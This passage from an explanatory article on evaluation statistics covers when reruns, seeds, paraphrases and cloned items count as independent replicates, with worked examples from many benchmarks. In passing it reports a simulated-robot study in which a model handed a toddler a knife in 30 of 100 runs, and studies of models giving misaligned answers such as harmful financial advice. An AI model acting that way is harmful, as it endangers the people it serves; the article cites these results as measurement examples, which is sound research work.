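The difference is large in real data too. With a US census sample of 2.6 million people, Abadie and colleagues estimated how much more people who attended college earn. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, and the one clustered by state was 0.0269. But the sample included every state, so the standard error didn't need to allow for a wider population of states. Their method, which accounts for this and for how college attendance varies within states, gave 0.0035.

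Suppose a company has 80,000 past support tickets from 300 customers and wants to know what share of the tickets a model could resolve. If the evaluator draws 1,000 tickets at random from the whole archive, the ordinary standard error is right even though tickets from the same customer resemble each other, and a design effect would only inflate it. If the evaluator instead picks ten customers at random and takes 100 tickets from each, the customers are the units. If the company wants to know about future customers, the evaluator has to analyse even the random draw from the archive by customer, because the 300 customers are now a sample themselves.

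Some cases fall in between. In the variance formula from the 2017 paper, the term for clustered sampling is multiplied by one minus the share of clusters sampled. In the example with 50 sources, if only 100 such sources exist, the source term is halved and the standard error falls from 3.05 points to 2.3. If only those 50 exist, the term is zero and the standard error is 1.13 points.

The way treatments are assigned can require clustering even when the sampling does not. If a whole cluster gets the same treatment, the cluster is the unit that has to be replicated for any claim about the treatment's effect, even if the researcher sampled the individuals at random.

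Hurlbert's core definition of pseudoreplication, the use of an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis, survives these objections. But the critics showed that the shortcuts for spotting the error are unreliable, since neither correlated scores nor a design with one unit per condition proves that an analysis is wrong. The evaluator has to name the population and say how the items were drawn from it. A report that gives 50% with an interval of plus or minus 0.8 points may be correct about its own 1,000 prompts, but a reader who wants to generalize to new scenarios needs the interval of plus or minus 6 points.

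## Are repeated runs or new random seeds independent replicates?

In the example with 10,000 responses, running every prompt a million times instead of ten improved the estimate for new sources by only 0.03 points. Reruns often help more. Their value depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from a model answering the same item differently each time, and how much comes from some items being harder than others.

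A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random, with the temperature controlling how strongly the picks favour the likeliest tokens. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence of picks, so a new seed can produce a new answer to the same question. If every run starts from an empty context, earlier answers do not influence later ones. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people cannot be retested this cleanly, because they cannot completely forget what they thought the first time.

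The runs are therefore independent once the item is fixed, but they all share its difficulty. If a model solves an item on the first run, the item is probably easy for that model, so the second run will probably succeed too.

### Variance between items and variance between runs

Suppose each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let x be the model's true success rate on an item drawn at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score of one run as s = x + ε, where ε is the luck of that run. The luck averages zero on every item, so it is uncorrelated with x and the two variances add:

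Var(s) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)].

Var(x) is the variance between items, written τ² above. The second term, σ², is the variance between runs on the same item, averaged over items. Wang calls them data noise and prediction noise.

Two runs on the same item have independent luck, so the only thing they share is x, and their covariance is τ². Dividing by the total variance gives their correlation:

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

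This is the intraclass correlation, ρ, with each item as a cluster of runs. With K runs on each of n items, the design effect is 1 + (K − 1)ρ and the effective sample size is nK/[1 + (K − 1)ρ]. As K grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of n/ρ. It equals nK only if ρ is zero, meaning the model has the same chance of success on every item.

Miller works through a case where the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6, which makes ρ one third. Averaging K runs per item leaves a variance of 1/12 + 1/(6K) per item. Compared with a single run, that is a reduction by the factor

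(1 + 2/K)/3.

Two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it in half, but no number of runs can bring it below one third of its original value. The standard error, being a square root, never falls below 58% of where it started. For 100 items the figures are:

| Runs per item | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct standard error (points) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
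| Standard error if every run counts as independent (points) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Effective sample size | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 294 | 300 |

With 100 runs per item, the pooled calculation understates the standard error almost sixfold. Adding 100 new items and running all 200 once would give the same standard error as running the original 100 four times each, with half as many responses.

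Rerunning can help less on real benchmarks than in Miller's example. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured ρ at 0.59 to 0.95 for several models on a code benchmark. Unlimited reruns would cut the standard error by 23% when ρ is 0.59, but by less than 3% when it is 0.95. *GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one run to twenty raised a reliability coefficient, on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.347 to 0.365.

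These values do not necessarily apply to other benchmarks. As *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains, the intraclass correlation depends on how consistent the agent is and how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. The same agent will have a high ρ on a mixture of trivial and impossible tasks and a lower ρ on tasks it solves about half the time.

For some tests, an evaluator can reach the limit without reruns. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can read off the probability of the correct option instead of sampling an answer. Miller recommends this where possible because it removes the variance between runs. It doesn't work when the model reasons in writing first, because the answer then depends on which reasoning it happens to write. In that case, Miller recommends choosing K large enough that σ²/K is small next to τ², averaging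 the runs on each item, and computing the standard error from the n averages.

### Error bars from reruns alone

Some evaluators run a whole benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the overall scores. Every run uses the same items, so this figure leaves out the variance between items. In Wang's example of 100 true-or-false questions, model A always gets the same 50 right and model B always gets the same 52 right, so an error bar based on reruns would have zero width. But the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about five points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that model B is better.

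Wang finds this fault in the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for AI agents. The same objection applies to training curves, which plot a benchmark score against the amount of training. Each point comes from the same questions, so when one model's curve stays above another's at every step, the points don't count as dozens of independent confirmations.

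Overall scores also give an imprecise estimate of the variance between runs, because five runs of a benchmark produce only five scores. The evaluator can get a more precise estimate by calculating the variance of the five answers to each question and averaging it over the questions. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate. The per-question method assumes that chance affects each question independently, which is true of decoding seeds.

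Reruns help more when an evaluator compares two models on the same items, because much of the effect of item difficulty is shared and cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. Wang found that variance between runs was usually the larger part of the total variance in such comparisons.

### What changes with a new seed

A paper that reports results "over five seeds" may have repeated any of several things, and they bring different amounts of new information.

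A new decoding seed gives a new run, which adds information about how the model behaves on the same items, up to the limit set by τ². Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce, but the result is still one draw from many possible ones. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on the exact same model. After even a small change to the model, the same seed can lead to quite different text, so using the same seed for two models does not match their sampling noise.

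Evaluators also use seeds to choose random subsets of a larger item bank. A new subset is more useful than a rerun because it brings in new items, but only until every item in the bank has been used. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, each subset has 200, and the model gets half the bank right with the same answers every time. The subset scores will have a standard deviation of 3.2 points around the full-bank score. Ten independently drawn subsets give 2,000 item scores, but they overlap and contain only about 890 different items. The standard error of their average is 3.2/√10, or 1.0 point, and with a hundred subsets it would be 0.3. These figures correctly measure how close the average is to the full-bank score. The standard error for similar items outside the bank cannot fall below 1.6 points, because the bank itself is a sample of 1,000 items.

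A bootstrap also uses a random seed, but its resamples add no new information about the model. The evaluator draws from the existing results with replacement until the resample is as large as the original data set, computes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of those averages estimates the standard error. Going from 1,000 resamples to 100,000 makes that estimate vary less from seed to seed, but adds no new answers from the model. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of resamples would therefore be a mistake.

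The bootstrap also has to resample the right units. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do engineering design, ran one agent three times on each of 26 tasks. Resampling only the runs within each task, which treats the tasks as fixed, gave a narrow 95% interval for the overall score, from 0.305 to 0.326. *PhysDesignBench* also used a two-stage bootstrap that treats the tasks as random by drawing tasks first and then runs within those tasks.

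A new training seed is a far bigger change than any of these, since it produces a different trained model.

### Temperature zero

Repeated runs on an item can differ slightly even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token and every run should in principle be identical. *GYROval* recounts that the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. They differed because a server processes many requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 completions were the same. Commercial providers generally do not guarantee identical outputs, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that results at temperature zero will not be fully deterministic.

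The 80 completions are not 80 replicates, even for a claim about that prompt at normal settings. Their differences depend on how busy the server was and are little evidence of how often the model would give each answer at its usual sampling temperature.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy, unless evaluators want to study the model at the lower temperature. When answers are scored one or zero, the variance between items and the variance between runs add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. If a lower temperature leaves μ unchanged, any drop in the variance between runs is therefore matched by an equal rise in the variance between items, which reruns cannot reduce.

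Miller's example is a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. At temperature zero, the model always answers an item correctly if that chance was above one half and always incorrectly if it was below. The variance between runs falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 items, enough reruns at the original temperature would bring the standard error down to about 2.9 points. At temperature zero, the standard error is 5.0 points, and rerunning the test doesn't reduce it.

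Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If the items' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from one third to 1, the expected score is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at temperature zero, and the variance between items increases about fivefold.

Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short computer programs, fit the first of these calculations. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the variance in comparisons between pairs of models was between runs. At 0.2, most of it was between items, though the total variance was similar.

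### GYROval: 6,750 answers to 225 vignettes

*GYROval* shows that the number of runs can be much larger than the effective sample size. Each of its 225 vignettes describes a situation and offers two defensible courses of action that express opposing values. *GYROval* ran each vignette at temperature zero on twenty models, 30 times on seventeen of them and 50 times on the other three.

That makes 6,750 answers for most models. The median model gave consistent answers about 99.5% of the time, and six models never varied. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.748 to 1, with a median of 0.985. The effective sample sizes ranged from 214 to 296, so even the largest was not much above the number of vignettes. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would understate the standard errors by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

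The choice of unit changed the results of a comparison between languages. Eleven of the models also answered a Russian translation of the same vignettes, and each was tested for a shift on two scales of values, for 22 tests in total. After correction for multiple testing, eleven shifts were significant with individual answers as the units, but none were significant with vignettes as the units. Before correction, the counts were twelve and two, and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

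The shifts were real for these vignettes. They averaged about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas randomly splitting one language's runs into halves produced differences of at most 0.0013. But the data do not establish that the models would shift in the same direction on other vignettes.

The authors also repeated the test on the eleven models at each vendor's recommended temperature and found no significant change in any model's scores. This gives some reassurance about the bias Miller warns of. But each test used only 112 vignettes, too few to rule out small shifts, and a choice between two options may be less sensitive to temperature than long reasoning.

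### The humanoid test: ten tasks, 100 episodes

Some repeated runs change more than the random seed. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test in which language models controlled a simulated robot on ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, the model had five practice episodes, in which it could write notes and code, followed by ten scored episodes. Each scored episode took place in a new scene with a different room, lighting, layout and task details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes.

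If the 100 episodes were independent, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 71%. But the results depended heavily on the task. Astra succeeded every time at the toy piano, the abacus, fitting parts at a conveyor and walking to a goal, and never at loading laundry. The remaining 21 successes came from the other five tasks.

Those totals put limits on the standard error with tasks as the units. If the 21 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the five tasks, the standard error across the ten task averages would be 11.4 points. If nearly all of them came from a couple of tasks, it would be about 16. With only ten units, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96, so even the more favourable case gives an interval from about 35% to 87%. This calculation also makes the generous assumption that the ten tasks are a random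 sample of the work a humanoid might do.

The new scenes still show that success at the piano did not depend on one melody in one room, which ten reruns of an identical scene could not have shown. The ten scenes are much closer to being replicates for a claim about playing short melodies on this toy piano under varied conditions.

Even then, all ten scored episodes of a task started from copies of the same notes, so anything the model happened to get right or wrong during practice, such as a piece of code or a guess about how the hand works, could affect all ten. The episodes are independent for a claim about Astra with those particular notes. To measure how reliably Astra learns the task, Artificial Analysis would have to repeat the practice from the beginning several times.

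### Claims for which runs are the right unit

Reruns are sometimes what a claim requires. Wang mentions tests whose questions matter in themselves, such as a driving theory test with a published list of questions, or an attempt to solve particular open problems in mathematics. The items in these cases are fixed, so only the variance between runs counts.

The same is true of behaviour in one specified situation. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026), Claude models controlled a simulated robot in six everyday scenarios. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. If the simulations are treated as independent, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, and the rate in that scenario is probably between 21% and 39%. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures and say that the results do not reflect real-world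 rates.

Runs are also the right unit for comparing different setups of an agent on one task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures how reliably a single run separates them, using an intraclass correlation in which the clusters are setups instead of items. A high value is now good news, because it means that most of the variance reflects real differences between the setups. If a single run has reliability ρ, the standard formula for the average of K runs is

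Kρ/[1 + (K − 1)ρ].

A reliability of 0.5 rises to 0.8 with four runs. The paper calculates reliability separately for each task because pooling the tasks would count differences in their difficulty as differences between the setups.

A measure called pass@k also depends on runs. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, which matters when a user can check the answers and keep a good one. If c of K runs succeed, the usual estimate is the chance that k runs picked at random from the K would include a success:

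1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in 20 runs, for instance, pass@5 is about 45%.

Models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in pass@k. Suppose one model always solves the same half of a benchmark and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every item. Both average 50%, but the first has a pass@10 of 50% and the second has a pass@10 of 99.9%. If a task requires ten successes in a row, the first succeeds on half of the items and the second on only about one in a thousand. One run per item can't distinguish these models, so repeated runs are needed. Estimating either model's average pass@k over new items still requires many items, each contributing one pass@k value.

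Rare failures take the most runs to detect. If a model fails on a certain prompt once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so 1,000 runs without a failure still allow a rate of 0.3%. That limit applies only to the prompt tested. Testing at temperature zero is little use for finding rare failures, because a model that gives a safe answer 99% of the time may give it every time once sampling is switched off.

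## Are paraphrased prompts independent replicates?

Rerunning a prompt shows how much a model's answer depends on chance, and paraphrasing it also shows how much the answer depends on wording. A paraphrase changes the words of a prompt but is meant to keep the facts, the question, the correct answer and the scoring rule the same. If an evaluator gives a model one arithmetic problem in twenty wordings, those are twenty replicates for the claim that the model can solve this problem however a user phrases it. They are still only one item for a claim about arithmetic problems in general.

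Most prompts have a part shared by all items, such as an instruction to pick one option and answer with its letter, and a part specific to each item, such as the question. Evaluators reword both, and the errors from rewording each average out differently.

### Shared effects and item-by-wording effects

A shared wording effect raises or lowers scores on the whole test, as an instruction can do by making the model more careful. An item-by-wording effect helps on some items and hurts on others. For example, replacing a technical term with an everyday word can make one question clearer and another vaguer.

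Suppose an evaluator presents each of k items in each of v wordings and runs every prompt r times. The variance of the average score is

τ²/k + ω²/v + γ²/(kv) + σ²/(kvr).

As before, τ² is the variance between items and σ² the variance between runs. The new terms are ω², the variance of the shared wording effect, and γ², the variance of the item-by-wording effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses the same terms in a longer formula that also covers judges and temperatures.

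Adding items or wordings will shrink the γ² term, but only adding wordings will shrink the ω² term. Li and Ni (2026) point out in *Measured or Real?* that if one wording makes every item easier, averaging over more items does not remove that shift.

For example, take a model that succeeds about 60% of the time, with τ² = 0.15, γ² = 0.03 and σ² = 0.06. Let ω² be 0.0009, so that a change of wording typically moves the whole score by 3 points. With one run per prompt, the standard errors in percentage points are:

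| Design | Responses | Same items, new wordings | New items, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items in one wording | 100 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 items in ten wordings each | 1,000 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 items, all in one wording | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 items, a tenth of them in each of ten wordings | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The usual error bar, computed from the spread of 1,000 scores, is about 1.5 points for all three of the larger designs. This is much too small for a claim about new items when the design has 100 items in ten wordings each, because the calculation treats every paraphrase as a separate item.

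The error is harder to spot when 1,000 items use one prompt wording, because nothing in that design looks like repetition. But the wording shifts all 1,000 scores together, so its effect doesn't show up in their spread. Averaging by item, which is safe for reruns, doesn't help here. Even with unlimited items, the standard error for new wordings would stay at 3 points. Spreading the same 1,000 items over ten wordings requires no more responses and nearly halves the standard error.

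To measure the shared effect, an evaluator can use the same wordings on every item, average over the items for each wording, and compare the averages. The standard deviation of those averages divided by √v, where v is the number of wordings, is the standard error for new wordings of the same items. A handful of wordings gives only a rough estimate. In Kishore's tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), which uses simulated data, four versions of a scoring prompt gave an estimated shared variance of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings.

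In the earlier example with 10,000 responses, the standard error for new wordings was 0.53 points because each clone had its own five paraphrases. Suppose the evaluator had instead used the same five instructions for every clone, and that 0.0004 of the 0.01 wording variance was shared across clones, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error would then roughly double, to 1.04 points.

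### Option order, examples and formatting

Evaluators make many other choices that change the prompt but not the question, such as how to order the answer options, whether to label them with letters or numbers, where to put line breaks, and how many solved examples to show first (the "shots" in "two-shot"). Like rewording, all of these choices can have shared and item-by-wording effects.

*The Unsampled Truth* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to open models of up to 14 billion parameters and varied each part of the prompt separately. In almost all of the models, changing the task instructions or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the questions did. Instructions and option symbols are usually the same for every item, so this is some reason to worry about effects shared across items, at least in small models.

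Li and Ni offer a rule for deciding which of these choices to average over. If the reported result specifies the setting, as "two-shot accuracy" does, the setting is part of the claim and needs its own score. If the result doesn't specify it, and any other reasonable setting would have served the same purpose, it is a replicate. The evaluator should classify each setting before seeing the data.

In one test, several small models answered 2,365 science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark, using four instructions combined with four option orders. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points on average. With two examples, it lost by 16.6. Averaging over both settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Much of the difference came from formatting, since Llama's drop with two examples disappeared when the examples were presented as earlier turns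 of a chat instead of as text before the question.

### When a paraphrase becomes a different test

Paraphrases are replicates only if they all measure the same thing. Messing therefore requires them to keep the task or scoring rubric, the benchmark content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method constant. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning is not a paraphrase of one for an immediate answer. Similarly, Kishore notes that adding a criterion to a scoring prompt makes it a different instrument, and advises having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting data. Paraphrases can also be too alike. If ten versions differ only by a comma, their scores will be nearly identical and the wording variance will look negligible.

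People disagree about where a rewording stops being equivalent. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) accepts typos, line breaks and synonyms as variants of one judging prompt, but treats a full rewording as a new instrument that needs its own validation. That distinction is reasonable for testing whether one fixed prompt is stable, but too strict when the claim is about a model's ability, because another evaluator would have written the prompt differently. Kishore and Messing also disagree about output format, which Kishore considers harmless to vary.

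Evaluators usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and ten paraphrases by one model are likely to share its vocabulary and sentence structure. If that style makes questions easier, it raises scores on all ten. The paraphrases then form a cluster, and adding more in the same style won't reduce the bias.

### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in fifteen ways. They added typos, dropped small words, split and merged words, padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, and added personas or emotional appeals. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o write three kinds of paraphrase, one changing mainly words, one mainly sentence structure, and one without restrictions. They tested six open-weight models and two commercial ones that newer models have since replaced. Some of the average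 scores, with no examples in the prompt, were:

| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 76.8% | 78.3–78.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 64.7% | 73.2% | 68.3–69.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 76.9% | 81.0–81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 21.9% | 45.3–46.7% |

The study's headline figure is a drop of about 21% in Llama 3.1 8B's performance when its prompts began and ended with five quotation marks. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two adjacent models swapped places.

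Most of the drop in scores came from added noise rather than paraphrasing. In the typo setting, each word had a 50% chance of being altered. Typos are a poor sample of the ways another evaluator might have phrased a question, though they may be a fair test of how a model copes with careless typing. The paraphrases moved most scores by a point or less. They even raised Llama 3.1 8B's, perhaps because, as Romanou and colleagues suggest, rewriting by a language model standardises the text and makes it easier.

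GPT-5 was the exception. Its three paraphrase scores are within about a point of one another, but all are around five points below its score on the original prompt. An evaluator who had seen only the paraphrases would have concluded that wording hardly mattered. GPT-4o's style may not have caused the drop, since adding a persona or an emotional appeal to the prompt also lowered GPT-5's score by about four points. Either way, the three paraphrases were not independent draws from all possible wordings.

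Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of individual scores into between-item and within-item parts, and attributed the within-item part to the prompt. That part was roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits on the effect of wording, because they ran each prompt once and could not separate that effect from run-to-run noise. The within-item part also combines ω² with γ², so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a larger benchmark would solve the problem.

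A language model checked whether the alterations preserved meaning in 2,400 of the riskiest cases and found only five in which the change had removed or altered something essential, for instance by splitting the phrase "greater than". But a prompt can keep its meaning and still stop measuring the intended ability, as happened when words were split and misspelled in HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The models copied the errors into their code, which then failed to run. Word-level changes cut Qwen 32B's score from 37% to under 1%.

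### Five paraphrases of 53,000 questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary paraphrases on a much larger scale in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They took about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each, and gave them to 34 models. They kept the answer options in the same order and took each model's single most probable token as its answer, which removed nearly all the randomness between runs.

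On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of a question 70% to 85% of the time. To see how rewording affected scores, Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each test, picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. Most models did worse on these than on the original. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 28 of the 34 models had an original score above the middle half of their scores on the reworded tests, five were within that range and one was below it. The models' rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.9 on every benchmark.

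With thousands of questions, item-by-wording effects mostly cancel, so a consistent drop points to something the paraphrases share. One possible cause is that models memorised the original questions in training, in which case the paraphrased score is the better measure of ability. Lunardi and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and the drop was somewhat more common on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not significant.

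The paraphrases may also have been harder than the original prompts, or have lost information. Lunardi and colleagues checked them mainly by how the models responded and left manual checks for later. They told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, models choose the right continuation of an unfinished passage, so a paraphrase that completed the passage could have changed the question. The stable rankings are more convincing than the drop, because a flaw in the paraphrases would affect all the models and partly cancel when the models are compared.

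### Why some studies find almost no effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring method caused the variation between prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and how the prompt asked for an answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they first used the usual automatic scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model instead judged whether Gemma-2's written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

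On MATH, automatic scoring that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions was about as stable as a language model judge, so the judge wasn't essential. The large swings on ARC-Challenge came mostly from how some templates interacted with a rigid scoring rule, which supports Messing's advice to keep the answer format fixed.

Individual answers still changed between templates. Human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all twelve templates, and the verdict changed for 14% of the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, it changed for 48%. A question whose verdict changes has a variance of between 0.08 and 0.25 across twelve templates, so if 14% of questions change, γ² is between about 0.01 and 0.035. Over 1,000 questions, these changes alone would make the average vary by 0.3 to 0.6 points from template to template. The observed 0.5 points is within that range, so any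 shared effect is probably small.

Other studies also attribute little of the variance to prompts. Messing attributes under 3% of the variance on MMLU to the prompt. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies and found that prompt variance was small compared with other sources, but three strategies are too few to estimate a variance well.

These results conflict less with those of Romanou and colleagues than they appear to. Typos and stray quotation marks hurt performance more than fluent rewording does, and some of these changes affect weaker models more. The studies also calculate different shares of variance. Romanou and colleagues measure the share of a single score's variance that lies within items, which is 38% in the example with τ² = 0.15. In the same example, wording accounts for 7% of the variance of the average score with 100 items in ten wordings each,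 and 82% with 1,000 items in one wording. All three calculations use the same model and questions, so the percentage of variance explained by wording means little without the evaluation design.

### Counting a prompt and its paraphrases once

When a claim covers new items, the simplest sound rule is to count each prompt and its paraphrases as one unit, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does. The study averages scores within each unit, then resamples whole units in its bootstrap. This reduces 5,200 scored responses in one part to 8 units, 2,100 in another to 83, and 670 in a third to 52. Where the study had saved only an overall rate, not individual scores, it calculated the interval as if there were 52 observations instead of 670.

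The rule can change a conclusion. For the measurements that counted all 195 prompts separately, the smallest detectable effect was 0.335 standard deviations, and the study concluded that any effect was smaller than 0.4. With the 75 units allowed under the study's own rule, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.54. The study therefore reports only that it found no significant effect, without limiting how large one might be.

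Grouping by prompt prevents paraphrases from counting as separate items, but it doesn't account for the effect of wording that every item shares, such as a common instruction. Measuring that effect requires testing several versions of the instruction.

Evaluators can also group prompts that are closely related but not paraphrases. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compares how often models give misaligned answers after seeing harmful text presented as an example conversation or as quoted excerpts. Its stricter test set had 35 questions, some of them template versions of others or variations on the same persona. The study sorted the questions into 16 families by their text alone, so the scores could not influence the grouping, and resampled families instead of questions. For harmful financial advice, the gap between the two presentations was about 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval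 from 13 to 45.

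## Are cloned items, or items from one source, independent replicates?

To make clones, an evaluator turns one item into a template by replacing its names and numbers with blanks, then fills the blanks in many different ways. The clones are different questions and, unlike paraphrases, usually have different answers. A model can get one right and the next wrong. Clones are replicates for a claim about the template, such as how often the model solves problems of exactly this form. For a claim about mathematics problems in general, the clones of one template form a cluster, and the templates are the units.

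Items can also share a source without being clones. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, multilingual tests include one problem translated into many languages, and coding tests often include many bugs from one software project.

### How a shared source makes results alike

Clones of a template need the same steps in the same order, so a model that misses a step on one clone will tend to miss it on the others. They also share any flaw in the template, such as an ambiguous phrase or a wrong formula for the answer.

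Translations of a problem have the same content in different languages. If a test has 250 problems, each in ten languages, the problems are the units for a claim about new problems in those languages. The languages are also units for the claim that a model is equally good at mathematics in any language, and the test has only ten of them.

Bugs from one repository share a programming language, conventions and a test system. A model that saw a lot of the project in training has an advantage on all of the project's bugs, and if the harness installs the project badly, the model may fail them all.

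Clustering also reduces the effective sample size more when repositories supply unequal numbers of bugs. The m in the design effect then becomes Σm²/Σm, an average that gives larger clusters more weight. For example, with 500 bugs from eleven repositories and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 92 if every repository supplies about 45 bugs, but 34 if one supplies 250 and the other ten supply 25 each.

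### Three benchmarks, three corrections

Miller used Anthropic's models to measure how much clustering matters on three benchmarks, dividing the clustered standard error by the naive one for each. DROP and RACE-H ask questions about passages of text, and MGSM has school mathematics problems in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Questions per source | Clustered / naive standard error | Implied ρ |
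|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The last column comes from squaring each ratio to get the design effect, then setting that equal to 1 + (m − 1)ρ and solving for ρ. This assumes clusters of equal size. If some DROP passages have many more questions than others, DROP's true ρ is lower than 0.54.

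The ratios differ so much because DROP has both larger clusters and more similar scores within them. DROP's ratio would fall from about 3 to about 1.5 if it had only 3.3 questions per passage, and RACE-H's would rise only to about 1.5 if it had 16.4.

MGSM's ρ is lower than one might expect for ten versions of the same problem. A model may well solve a problem in one language and fail it in another that it knows less well. Evaluators therefore have to estimate ρ from the scores rather than guess it from how similar the items look.

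### DiagnosticIQ: 118 rules and 5,180 questions

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a test of industrial maintenance built from 118 rules that engineers wrote. Each rule lists sensor readings that point to a fault, along with the causes or repairs a technician should check. Software splits each rule into every combination of readings that would trigger it, then pairs each combination with various sets of answer options. This produces 6,690 multiple-choice questions, of which 5,180 ask for the most relevant action, or about 45 per rule.

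The paper reports an average intraclass correlation of 0.896 for these questions. That gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130, hardly more than the number of rules. By this formula, the 95% interval for a model scoring 75% should be 7.5 points either side instead of the naive 1.2, or about six times wider.

But De Silva and colleagues also computed intervals directly from the rule averages, and those were only 3.2 times wider than the question-level intervals (±4.1 points instead of ±1.3). They describe the sixfold figure as a looser bound, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. If ρ were 0.9, a model would get nearly all or nearly none of each rule's questions right, and the rule averages of a model scoring 75% would have a standard deviation of about 41 points. The actual standard deviation averaged 22 points, and only 7% of the rule averages were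 exactly 0% or 100%.

A ratio of 3.2 implies a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The figure of 0.896 is probably the reliability of the rule averages, not the correlation between single questions, since averaging 45 questions per rule at ρ = 0.2 gives a reliability of 0.92. The smaller correction is therefore more believable.

The choice of unit still affects how to read the leaderboard. An appendix to the paper calls Claude Opus 4.6's lead statistically distinguishable, based on rating intervals computed by resampling questions. With rules as the units, no difference among the top four models was significant. The p-value for the top two was 0.51, compared with 0.15 when every question was treated as independent.

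The rules may themselves be clustered by equipment type. They cover 16 types, and air handling units, which circulate air through a building, account for 58% of the questions. For a claim about maintaining new types of equipment, each equipment type would count as one independent replicate.

### What clones can establish

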